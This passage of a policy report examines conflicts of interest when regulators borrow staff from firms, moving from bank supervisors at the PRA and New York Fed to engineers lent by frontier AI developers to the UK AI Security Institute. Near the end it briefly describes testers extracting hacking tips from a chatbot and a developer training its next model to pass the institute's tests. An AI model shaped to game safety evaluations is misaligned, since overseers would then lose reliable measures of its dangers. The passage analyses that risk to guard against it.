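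The PRA has good reason to keep a returning supervisor away from the host bank for several years, because SEC accountants missed errors at clients of their old firm. It would then be unable to use the supervisor's most detailed knowledge, which is about that bank, but the supervisor could still apply what they learned about mortgage models in general when reviewing other banks. The PRA should therefore send people to learn skills that many firms use rather than to learn about one important firm.

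### Supervisors stationed inside banks

There seems to be no good study of supervisors on secondment to banks. The closest well-documented comparison is the examiners whom the Federal Reserve Bank of New York stations inside the largest American banks. Like secondees, they see the bank's staff every day, but they work for the regulator, take its instructions and can demand documents from the bank. A secondee works for the bank and has no such power. Secondees should therefore be more inclined to adopt the bank's outlook, but an examiner who adopts it can do harm immediately.

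In the spring of 2009 William Dudley, the New York Fed's president, asked David Beim to find out why the bank had failed to see the financial crisis coming. Beim was a finance professor at Columbia University who had been a banker in the 1980s. He had unlimited access, a team of eight senior New York Fed staff, and a promise that the results would stay secret, which he thought made the team bolder. According to the news organisation ProPublica, they interviewed dozens of employees.

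Beim's 27-page report described managers who sought consensus and weakened examiners' findings by putting them through many layers of review. Examiners were afraid to contradict their superiors. A number of people believed that supervisors had shown banks "excessive deference" and so had been less forceful in finding and following up problems. One supervisor told the team, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Senior officials asked Beim to remove that remark, and he refused. The remark became public in 2011, when the official inquiry into the crisis released his report among hundreds of other documents.

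These were the opinions of staff at an institution that had just failed, and some may have been glad to blame its culture. Beim also had no comparison group of examiners who worked at a distance from the banks. The closest substitute was the risk specialists, who visited banks to examine particular subjects. They complained that the managers stationed at the banks controlled access and deferred too much to the banks, but the two groups were rivals, so the specialists were not neutral.

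Beim attributed some of the deference to a natural wish to stay on good terms with people one sees every day. Yet in a 1997 review he had advised the New York Fed to monitor banks continuously instead of once a year and to spend more time understanding their businesses. That advice was reasonable, but it is hard to follow without increasing the risk of deference.

The New York Fed (2014) said it had included Beim's recommendations in a major reform that began in 2011. It gave each of the largest firms a dedicated team of 12 to 40 people, led by a senior officer. It also moved its risk specialists into the banks, which put more examiners in daily contact with bankers, even though Beim's report was about deference to banks.

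*Improving Financial Institution Supervision*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, criticises Beim for treating capture as a managerial problem and neglecting its causes. The criticism is partly fair, since he offered little to counter the appeal of bank salaries. But managers can do something about layers of review that weaken findings, and he suggested, for example, that they grade examiners on their willingness to contradict the boss.

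### Carmen Segarra at Goldman Sachs

Carmen Segarra was one of the specialists the New York Fed hired after the review. She was a lawyer who had spent more than 13 years helping banks, including Citigroup and Société Générale, comply with regulations. The Fed hired her in October 2011, placed her inside Goldman Sachs and dismissed her within seven months. Worried by what she saw, she had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings and conversations, which ProPublica and the radio programme This American Life made public in September 2014.

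Some of the recordings concern Goldman's January 2012 deal with the Spanish bank Santander. Goldman agreed to hold some of Santander's shares in its Brazilian subsidiary for a few years, which reduced the capital Santander needed. Michael Silva, who led the New York Fed's team at Goldman, put Goldman's fee at $40 million. He called the deal "legal but shady" and told his team that he wanted to keep Goldman nervous.

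Segarra found a clause that seemed to require Goldman to get the New York Fed's agreement. When a Goldman executive said the clause was only for the firm's own benefit, the regulators moved on. After the meeting, one examiner worried that pressing too hard might discourage Goldman from volunteering such information in future. The law required Goldman to provide whatever the New York Fed asked for, though examiners can only ask about deals they know about.

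Segarra's dismissal followed a different dispute, over whether Goldman had a firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest that met Federal Reserve guidance. She had concluded that it did not, and she and another examiner said that specialists stationed at other banks had agreed with her. Then a member of Silva's team pointed out that Goldman's code of conduct had a section on conflicts. In a recorded meeting, Silva repeatedly pressed her to accept that Goldman had a policy, and suggested she say that it had the basic pieces of one but that the policy needed dramatic improvement. She refused, but said her superiors could overrule her once she had submitted her finding. About a week later, on 23 May 2012, the New York Fed dismissed her.

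Two compliance experts told ProPublica, on condition of anonymity, that the code would not count as a firm-wide policy under the guidance. If they are right, Segarra's finding was sound, though Silva, with his wording, would also have told Goldman to do much better. Goldman replied that it had long had a comprehensive approach to conflicts and that Segarra's claim was plainly wrong. It added that she had applied unsuccessfully for jobs there.

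The New York Fed categorically rejected the allegations about its supervision. It said it had dismissed Segarra solely for her performance, that she had no previous experience as an examiner, and that senior colleagues had taken her concerns about Goldman's policy seriously. It also pointed out that she had demanded $7 million to settle her claim. The recordings partly support the criticism of her manner, since she sometimes interrupted people, including her bosses. One former colleague said her questions could be embarrassingly direct but needed asking.

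Segarra sued the New York Fed and three of its employees in October 2013 under a law that protects whistleblowers at banking agencies. A district court dismissed the case the following April, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in September 2015. *Segarra v. Federal Reserve Bank of N.Y* (2015) held that the law did not cover the three employees because they were not working on behalf of the federal deposit insurer. The court called her attempt to bring them within the law "frankly quite silly". A companion order, *Segarra v. Federal Reserve Bank* (2015), held that her complaint against the New York Fed did not state a valid legal claim. The case ended before trial, so no court decided whether Goldman's policy was adequate or why the New York Fed fired her.

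The recordings are good evidence that Segarra's managers pressed her to soften a finding about Goldman, but weaker evidence that they did so out of sympathy for the bank. Much of the caution seems to have come from inside the regulator. Silva had wanted to challenge the Santander deal, but the New York Fed's general counsel "reined me in", as he put it, for fear of claiming powers the institution did not have. On the conflicts policy, Silva told Segarra that the New York Fed's lawyers disagreed with her.

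Segarra, who came from banks, took a harder line than Silva, who had joined the New York Fed as a law clerk in 1992, so their case also does not fit the usual fear about industry experience. Fortune's *Stung by criticism, Fed will review how it supervises large banks* (2014) reports a call, amid the criticism of the Fed that autumn, for it to fill two empty board seats with people who had no links to Wall Street. A similar rule for examiners would have excluded Segarra.

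### Rotation and its cost

Regulators usually address overfamiliarity by moving supervisors to a different firm every few years. The PRA moves its managerial supervisors after five years at most. The FCA limits lead managers and lead supervisors to four years with a firm, records how long each has served, and requires approval for any extension. The New York Fed says regular rotation keeps its examiners independent.

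Rotation should reduce the influence of friendships that grow slowly and of the hope of a job at a particular bank. It would do little about the capture that Beim's interviewee noticed within three weeks. It also would not have helped much at Goldman, where Segarra was new and Silva had never been an examiner before he took over the team. New supervisors will soon learn not to make awkward findings if the regulator's managers discourage them.

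The regulator also loses knowledge when it seconds a supervisor to industry, which is why the Lords committee's complaint about frequent changes of supervisor matters. The bank has to explain its business again to the new supervisor, who may not know which of last year's promises the bank failed to keep, and this may suit the bank.

The limits are compatible with the complaint, because a limit of four or five years does not explain why anyone would leave after one. If a team of five supervisors each stay with a bank for five years, and one leaves each year, they will have been with it for about two and a half years on average. If they each stay for 18 months, the average falls to nine months. Both teams comply with the PRA's limit, but only the second would give the bank much reason to complain.

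The regulators therefore addressed only part of the committee's point. The FCA cited its four-year maximum and declined a separate review because it was already changing how it supervises firms. Woods said that the PRA monitors how long supervisors stay in post. Neither gave the average time a supervisor spends with a firm, which would show whether the complaint was justified. A regulator could set a minimum stay of two or three years alongside the maximum, with exceptions for promotion and personal reasons.

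Outward secondments would add to the turnover. When a supervisor leaves for a year at a bank, the firms they supervised have to get used to someone else, and may have to adjust again if the supervisor returns. The PRA could limit the disruption by seconding supervisors when they were due to move to a different firm's supervision team anyway. A supervisor who had finished four years supervising one bank could spend a year on secondment at a second and then join the team supervising a third.

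### Lending staff to attract foreign firms

The PRA's loan of staff to the Office for Investment: Financial Services is harder to judge, because the host is part of government and cannot pay bankers' salaries. But the service exists to attract "the world's best financial services businesses", in the words of a Treasury minister in Parallel Parliament's *Office for Investment* (2025). A supervisor sometimes has to keep firms out or raise their costs.

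The City of London Corporation, one of the partners in the service, is the local authority for London's main financial district and also promotes the industry. When the government announced the service in March 2025, the City of London Corporation (2025) said it had called for the idea and that the UK needed to "regulate for growth, not just risk". In *Regulating for growth*, it calls for a regulatory system that "unabashedly prioritises growth". By law, the PRA must put growth second to its main objectives.

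The service also has an advisory committee of senior business figures. According to the City of London Corporation's *Office for Investment*, its members include executives from Goldman Sachs International, Citi UK, AXA UK and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. The PRA or the FCA already regulates some of these firms. The PRA's secondees may never meet the committee, but they work for a service that takes advice from firms their colleagues supervise.

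The service had support from the regulators' leaders as well as the City. Finance Connect's *Bank of England could launch concierge service for foreign investment* reports that Woods had himself suggested a similar service, modelled on the approach of Singapore's financial regulator, in a letter about how the PRA could support growth. At the launch, the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, spoke of "maximising the UK's attractiveness as a place to do business", according to UKTN's *Chancellor launches concierge service to drive investment into UK* (2025). A secondee might therefore find that the service's outlook differs little from that of their own senior managers.

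Much of the work is compatible with supervision. Regulators ordinarily explain how to apply for authorisation, and someone from the PRA can do this more accurately than an official who has never read an application. An honest secondee might also save time by telling a foreign bank early that its plans would not meet the rules.

The difficulty comes when the secondee returns to the regulator. A PRA specialist might spend six months persuading a foreign bank to open in London and tell it that its capital plan looks sensible. If the specialist then assesses the bank's application at the PRA, rejecting the plan would mean admitting that the earlier advice was wrong. The bank could fairly complain that it was misled, and the specialist might approve a weak plan to avoid the embarrassment.

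For that reason, someone who has promoted the UK to a firm cannot properly supervise it soon afterwards, even if they could do both jobs well at different times. A returning secondee should stay out of the applications and early supervision of any firm they helped. While at the service, secondees could explain the PRA's rules but should leave PRA colleagues to say whether a firm's plan meets them. Woods did not tell the Lords whether the PRA restricts secondees in these ways.

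The PRA could also offer this help without lending staff. In October 2025 it and the FCA opened a joint unit that gives fast-growing firms a dedicated point of contact, and a minister listed it alongside the new service in Parallel Parliament's *Secondary International Competitiveness and Growth Objective (FSR Committee Report) Debate* (2026). A similar contact point for foreign firms would keep the staff under managers whose first duty is safety. But it would also give those firms one more office to deal with, which the government created the service to avoid.

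## Borrowing engineers from frontier AI developers

The people who best understand the most capable AI models are mostly current or recent employees of the few companies that build them. A public body that wants to test those models therefore has a similar problem to a regulator checking a bank's mortgage model. As of late 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) seems to solve it mainly by hiring people. The US government has a scheme that takes in employees on leave from technology companies, while the European Union keeps developers' employees off the expert panel that helps enforce its AI law.

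### Former employees at the AI Security Institute

The British government set up AISI in November 2023. Its staff test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks, often before release. It has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) in its *DSIT annual report and accounts 2025 to 2026*. The government abolished DSIT in 2026 and moved AISI to the Cabinet Office.

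Several of AISI's leaders came from developers. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was governance lead at OpenAI before joining the institute (Markson, 2025, *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*). Its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, according to the AI Security Institute. The institute has more than 100 technical staff from companies, universities and non-profit laboratories. Others came from British intelligence agencies (The Star, 2026, *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*). The leaders changed employers and are not on loan, so the studies of the revolving door apply more directly to them than to secondees.

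AISI hires quickly by civil service standards. The people it wants are used to starting a job about a week after applying, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The commission enforces fair and open competition for government jobs, but it lets AISI skip this for some posts if AISI meets agreed conditions, including technical and behavioural interviews.

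The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 15 AISI appointments at senior pay for April to September 2025, including a head of alignment and several engineers. All 15 were 24-month temporary jobs, and none was a secondment. The same list has 12 lawyers on loan to the Competition and Markets Authority for five to eight months, under a programme for lawyers at UK law firms, so it does include secondments. But it leaves out more junior staff and anyone whose name the government has withheld, and AISI could have borrowed engineers in either group.

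An engineer on a 24-month AISI contract, like an SEC accounting fellow, will soon need another job, and the developers whose models AISI tests are obvious places to look.

### What UK departments have disclosed

In 2025 several UK public bodies received the same Freedom of Information request about people seconded to them by technology and AI companies since 5 July 2024. The request covered how many there were, who had paid, and what they did. The Serious Fraud Office replied that it had no such secondees. The ICO's *IC-384708-Z6P6* (2025) and The National Archives' *Secondments from AI & Tech Companies* record that neither body held the information.

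DSIT was the department most likely to have such secondees, but it does not seem to have published an answer. Feryal Clark, then a minister there, told Parliament in March 2025 that the department's business units held the data on secondments. But she also said that the department had taken nobody from the consultancy Hakluyt since July 2024 (Clark, 2025, *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*), and she gave the same answer about the software company Palantir. DSIT could evidently ask its units about a named company, so it could have asked them about OpenAI or Anthropic.

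The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology did borrow people to work on AI. Its *Response* to a different request says that its work meant "significant numbers of secondees and fixed term technical hires", and gives AISI as an example of the technical hires. A table of appointments from the summer of 2024, in the UK government's *Response* to a similar request, labels an AI policy manager as a secondee but does not label the technical staff at AISI that way.

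Shone (2026) later reported in *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute*, an investigation for the news site openDemocracy, that some of the policy secondees came from the Tony Blair Institute, the Ellison Institute of Technology and the AI consultancy Faculty. Faculty lent DSIT a mid-level employee for four months from October 2024, and the government declined to describe that person's work. The Tony Blair Institute paid for one of its policy advisers to spend 11 months at DSIT, and he wrote on LinkedIn that he had advised on delivering the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan. The government told openDemocracy that it made "no apologies" for bringing in expertise from universities and industry, and that the usual ethics rules covered all secondees.

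None of these firms is a frontier AI developer. Faculty does sell AI services to government, however, and it won its two largest public contracts, worth £6 million and £4.5 million, after Labour took office. openDemocracy produced no evidence that the secondee had anything to do with either contract.

DSIT also ran a fellowship with the trade association techUK that offered 25 industry secondees part-time, 12-month placements in subjects including AI. A part-time secondee may go back to the home company every week, so the problems that a bank's modeller has after a year at the PRA would start in the first few days.

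More disclosure would not be difficult. The Civil Service Commission's *December 2025 Exceptions at and above Pay Band 2* (2026) lists an "Industry Secondee" at the Treasury for 18 months to work on reform of consumer credit law, but omits the secondee's employer, which outsiders would most want to know.

### The US Tech Force

The American counterpart of AISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Its employees are subject to federal laws on conflicts of interest and outside pay, which make ordinary secondments from companies difficult. A government-wide scheme called the Tech Force now partly avoids that difficulty, but it is unclear whether any of its recruits work at CAISI.

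In December 2025, the Trump administration announced the Tech Force, a scheme to recruit about 1,000 technologists, according to Defense One's *After shedding thousands of feds, Trump admin's new 'Tech Force'* (2025). Most were to be early-career engineers. The scheme was also to take more than 100 managers from over twenty companies, including OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026). Some managers would take unpaid leave for one or two years and earn a government salary while formally remaining employees of their companies. This is very close to a secondment, except that the government also employs them.

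The recruits' shares were the main legal obstacle. Technology companies often pay employees partly in restricted stock units, which are promises of shares that "vest", or become the employee's, in instalments while they stay with the company. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which runs the scheme, feared that section 209, the ban on outside pay for government work, would force recruits to give up their unvested stock, and called this "an existential challenge".

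In March 2026 the US Department of Justice advised in *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (2026) that the shares could generally keep vesting. Section 209 applies only if there is an intentional, direct link between the payment and the government work. The department reasoned that a company is not paying for government service if it awarded the stock for earlier work and would let it vest during other kinds of leave. In the department's example, an employee receives an award in December 2024 that vests every quarter for three years, then spends 12 months in government, during which a third of the award vests.

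The lawyers attached several conditions. Companies should choose nominees only after making any discretionary stock awards, because a generous award just before a nomination could look like payment for going. The lawyers assumed that recruits would work on particular technology projects, would not make policy, and would stay out of any matter affecting their home company. They also assumed a large, publicly traded company with a varied business, and did not cover start-ups, whose stock arrangements are less standard. A developer that earned nearly all its money from AI models would fit those assumptions less well than Microsoft.

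Richard Painter, an ethics lawyer in George W. Bush's White House, told Nextgov/FCW that advising on AI while owning AI stock would have been "a no-go" in that White House. Cynthia Brown, of a watchdog group, objected that the government had recently pushed out thousands of its own technologists and was now replacing them with people who might still be loyal to a company. OPM can fairly argue that the scheme needs the exemption because few engineers would give up a large stock award for a year of public service, but the exemption leaves in place the conflict that worried Painter.

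According to the OPM, partner companies nominate their employees and help create routes back into the private sector. Nominating employees gives the companies the same power over selection as a bank that chooses which modeller to lend.

### The EU's scientific panel

The European Commission enforces the EU's AI Act through its AI Office, which can draw on a panel of 60 outside experts. The panel advises on the risks of general-purpose models and can send the office formal alerts about them. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars these experts, throughout their two-year term, from being employed by any AI provider or having a contract with one that could affect their independence. These rules would exclude a secondee or a Tech Force manager.

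The bar covers all providers, not just the one whose model the expert is examining, so it is much wider than ordinary recusal. But an engineer could resign from a developer one day and join the panel the next, and the rules do not expressly ban owning a developer's shares. Experts must declare any interest that outsiders might reasonably think compromises them, and the Commission publishes the declarations.

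An alert needs the support of a simple majority of the panel, and a request for the Commission to demand information from a developer needs the support of a third. So a single member with a hidden loyalty could not easily start or stop either. That member might still have a lot of influence over the wording of a technical opinion, because the Commission may give each task to one lead expert and two contributors.

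These rules apply to outside advisers, not the AI Office's own staff, so they are a poor guide to whom the office employs. They do show that a public body can recruit 60 AI experts without taking anyone who is on a developer's payroll.

### How the AI industry differs from finance

Financial regulators' experience with seconded bankers is only partly useful to a body like AISI, because banking and AI development differ in ways that would change a secondment's effects.

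| | UK finance | Frontier AI | Consequence for a loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | About 1,500 under the PRA | A handful at the frontier | Recusal takes away much more of the work |
| Pay in shares | Mainly senior staff | Common among engineers | Larger personal stake in the employer |
| Useful life of knowledge | Often years | Sometimes months | More reason to borrow, and secrets lose value sooner |
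| Secrecy | A criminal offence covers firms' data | AISI has no law of its own | Leaks are harder to punish |
| Host's powers | Can demand data and set capital | AISI cannot demand models | The home company can withdraw its cooperation |

Shares could matter far more to an engineer than to the mortgage modeller, who stood to lose only £400 from a 1% fall in the share price. If an engineer on loan had £1 million of unvested stock, a 1% fall would cost them £10,000, and a serious warning from AISI about the company's main product might well cause a larger fall.

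The case of Ian Hogarth, AISI's former chair, shows how strict a shareholding rule can be. Hogarth, a technology investor, owned shares in Anthropic and several other AI companies when the government appointed him in June 2023. He agreed to sell the Anthropic shares at their June 2023 value, so he gained nothing from any later rise. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* also records that he would stay out of procurement decisions involving companies he had invested in, and would not pass non-public information to outside interests.

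An engineer cannot sell stock that has not vested. The nearest equivalent to selling it would be a promise to give up any gain in its value during the secondment. If the stock was worth £1 million on arrival and £1.2 million six months later, the promise would cost the engineer £200,000, and few engineers would volunteer to make it. It would also not cover gains after the secondment ended, which might partly reflect the engineer's work at AISI.

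#### How quickly knowledge goes out of date

In tests by the AI Security Institute, two recent Chinese models that anyone can download performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

This measures how soon other developers catch up, not how soon an engineer's skills become outdated. Someone who is good at testing models will probably still be good at it in two years, but an engineer who left a developer in 2024 may know little about how it trains models in late 2026. The argument that regulators should borrow people because the specialists they hire fall behind is therefore stronger in AI than in banking.

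Secrets should lose their value faster too, though officials have been cautious about assuming so. The former prime minister Rishi Sunak wanted to advise Anthropic 14 months after he last had access to government information. The UK government's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* said the gap had made his knowledge less current, but that it was "hard to demonstrate" that all of it was obsolete.

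#### Secrecy and powers

Section 348 protects what banks tell the PRA, but not what developers tell AISI. AISI has to rely on its agreements with developers and on the general law about confidential and official information. The EU's panel members sign a declaration of confidentiality and have a duty of secrecy under the EU treaties, but the sanction for a breach in the panel's own rules is dismissal.

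A leak would probably hurt AISI more than the PRA. A bank that distrusts the PRA still has to send it data, but AISI has no legal power to make a developer share a model. If an engineer from one developer leaked details of another's unreleased model, the second developer could stop sending models. AISI's access is already fragile. According to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), the White House reportedly asked American developers in September 2026 to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them, and AISI got its access back only after 17 days.

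AISI cannot block a release or fine anyone, so a secondee could not win the home company a lenient rule as a modeller at the PRA might. But a company could still gain from capturing AISI, because ministers decide whether to propose rules partly on what AISI tells them is dangerous. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy when the government's testing bodies were still new. Fifteen named agenda-setting as a way for industry to gain influence, and seven named the status of people from industry. These were opinions about industry as a whole, not findings about secondees. Still, an engineer who persuaded AISI that some danger was not worth testing for would be setting the agenda in this sense.

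### Recusal with three leading developers

The PRA supervises about 1,500 firms, so a secondee kept away from their home bank can still work on nearly all of them. Recusal is harder than it looks from the number of firms, because a large bank takes up far more of the PRA's time than a credit union, but the secondee still has plenty to do.

Suppose AISI has 30 models to test, ten each from the three leading developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and borrows an engineer from one of them. Recusing the engineer from testing their employer's models rules out a third of the work. The remaining 20 models all belong to the employer's two closest rivals.

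Including more developers would reduce the share of work lost to recusal but would not remove the conflict of interest. With six developers and five models each, a seconded engineer would be recused from only a sixth of the work, but the other 25 models would still come from competitors of the engineer's employer.

With so few competitors, the engineer's employer also gains more from a rival's setback. Suppose a bad test result delays a rival's model, and £90 million of business moves in equal shares to the two other leading developers. The engineer's employer, as one of the two, gains £45 million. If one of 20 equal mortgage lenders lost the same amount, each of the other 19 would gain less than £5 million. The American law on financial interests often would not apply to a decision about one of an employer's many rivals, but it might apply to a test that could delay one of only three leading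 models. If it did, the engineer could not test any leading developer's models.

The same difficulty arose at ARIA, a British public agency that funds ambitious research. Its chair, Matt Clifford, decided in the summer of 2026 to take a job at Anthropic. In August officials agreed that he could stay as chair if he kept out of decisions that could benefit the company. The news became public on 2 September. Two days later Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked the government in the committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) whether any conflict was too large to manage through recusal. Clifford resigned on 6 September, saying that he did not want the new job to distract from ARIA's work.

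He stayed for a two-month handover under wider restrictions. The restrictions kept him out of decisions that could influence the AI sector in ways that disproportionately benefited Anthropic, and barred ARIA from agreeing any partnership with the company, the science minister explained in a letter (McDonald, 2026). The minister did not give an example of a conflict too large for recusal. But officials had to extend the restrictions from one company's business to much of the sector, even though ARIA only funds research. Similar restrictions at a body that only tests AI models would leave such a person with much less to do.

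### An engineer on loan for six months

Testing a model's safeguards involves judging how hard to try to break them. AISI staff took about six hours to get hacking tips from a new OpenAI chatbot, The Star reported. A tester who gave up after four hours would have reported that its safeguards had held. An engineer on loan could favour the home company by giving up early on its model or trying unusually hard on a rival's, and could sincerely believe that both efforts were reasonable.

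| Safeguard from finance | Does it survive? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Code of conduct and declarations | Yes | They must cover unvested stock |
| Host pays the salary | Partly | Stock may be worth more than the salary |
| Limits on shareholdings | Mostly not | The engineer cannot sell unvested stock |
| Recusal from the home firm | Mostly not | Only direct rivals remain |
| Permanent staff make the decisions | Yes | They must also decide how long each test runs |
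| Limits on access | Only with different work | Using a rival's model reveals what it can do |
| Device checks and exit interviews | Yes | They work as they do at a bank regulator |
| Bar on certain work after return | Yes | It can end when the rival's model is released |
| Public register | Yes | AISI could list companies without naming people |

The bar on later work may suit AI better than banking. If a seconded engineer had seen a rival's unreleased model, the home company could keep them off competing products until the rival released it, which might take weeks. The bar would have to last longer if the engineer had learned something the release would not reveal, such as how the rival's safeguards worked.

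Limits on access are harder to apply to these engineers. The PRA can show a secondee only a few pages of a rival's mortgage model, but an engineer can hardly spend a day testing an unreleased AI model without learning roughly how good it is.

It would be better to have an engineer on loan help AISI design tests using models that anyone can download. Permanent staff could then run the tests on the leading developers' unreleased models. AISI's measurements suggest that, on cyber tasks at least, the downloadable models are only months behind the leading ones. The engineer would never see a rival's secrets, and recusal would hardly matter because none of the work would involve judging a competitor's product.

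The engineer would still learn how AISI tests models. Back at the home company, they could help train its next model to pass those tests, much as KPMG prepared for inspections once it knew which audits the inspectors had chosen. AISI's permanent staff would have to write the final test questions themselves and keep them from the engineer. They would also need enough expertise to notice if the engineer had designed tests that suited the home company's models. A developer might be less keen to lend a good engineer on these terms, and its reluctance would give AISI some evidence of why it had wanted to lend one.

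### Other ways to get the same knowledge

AISI's record suggests that it may not need to borrow many engineers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with attracting leading technical people despite paying less than private companies. An engineer who has resigned from a developer and sold their shares has no manager to return to and no stock to protect, though they may still have friends at the company and habits of thought they learned there. SEC accountants' bias towards their old firms' clients was strongest for the first three to five years. If AISI kept former OpenAI staff away from OpenAI's models for that long, the restriction would cover their whole 24-month appointment. AISI could manage this as long as enough of their colleagues came from elsewhere.

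Academics have no developer to return to, and the EU panel shows that a public body can recruit experts who work for no AI provider. But academics may know less about how companies train their largest models, and many depend on developers for research money or access. Ten of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed named such academic capture as a route to influence. A public body should therefore ask academics about grants and free computing as well as jobs.

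A public body could instead borrow one engineer from each of the three leading developers and not let them test their own company's models. Each company's models would then have two borrowed testers, both from its rivals. This would prevent engineers from favouring their own employer, but any developer could complain that its testers were hostile, and permanent staff would have to judge whether a harsh result was fair. It would also give no protection where all three developers wanted the same thing, such as shorter tests before release, so at least one borrowed person should come from outside the industry.

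Governments could also place their own evaluators inside developers to watch how models are trained and tested, instead of bringing developers' employees into government. The evaluators would stay on the public payroll and receive no stock. The New York Fed's experience of stationing examiners in banks suggests that they might become too deferential. AISI's staff would have even more reason to defer, because they couldn't demand documents as the Fed's examiners could, and the company could ask them to leave. The arrangement would suit the European Commission better, since the AI Act lets it demand information from developers and appoint experts to evaluate their models.

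Hiring former employees who have sold their shares looks better than borrowing current ones for testing unreleased models. AISI can already hire them. Both kinds of recruit would need to stay away from some models, but only the borrowed engineer has a job and a stock award at one of the companies concerned. Loans make more sense for a few months of work on test methods, where the engineer may know things too new for former employees to have learned.
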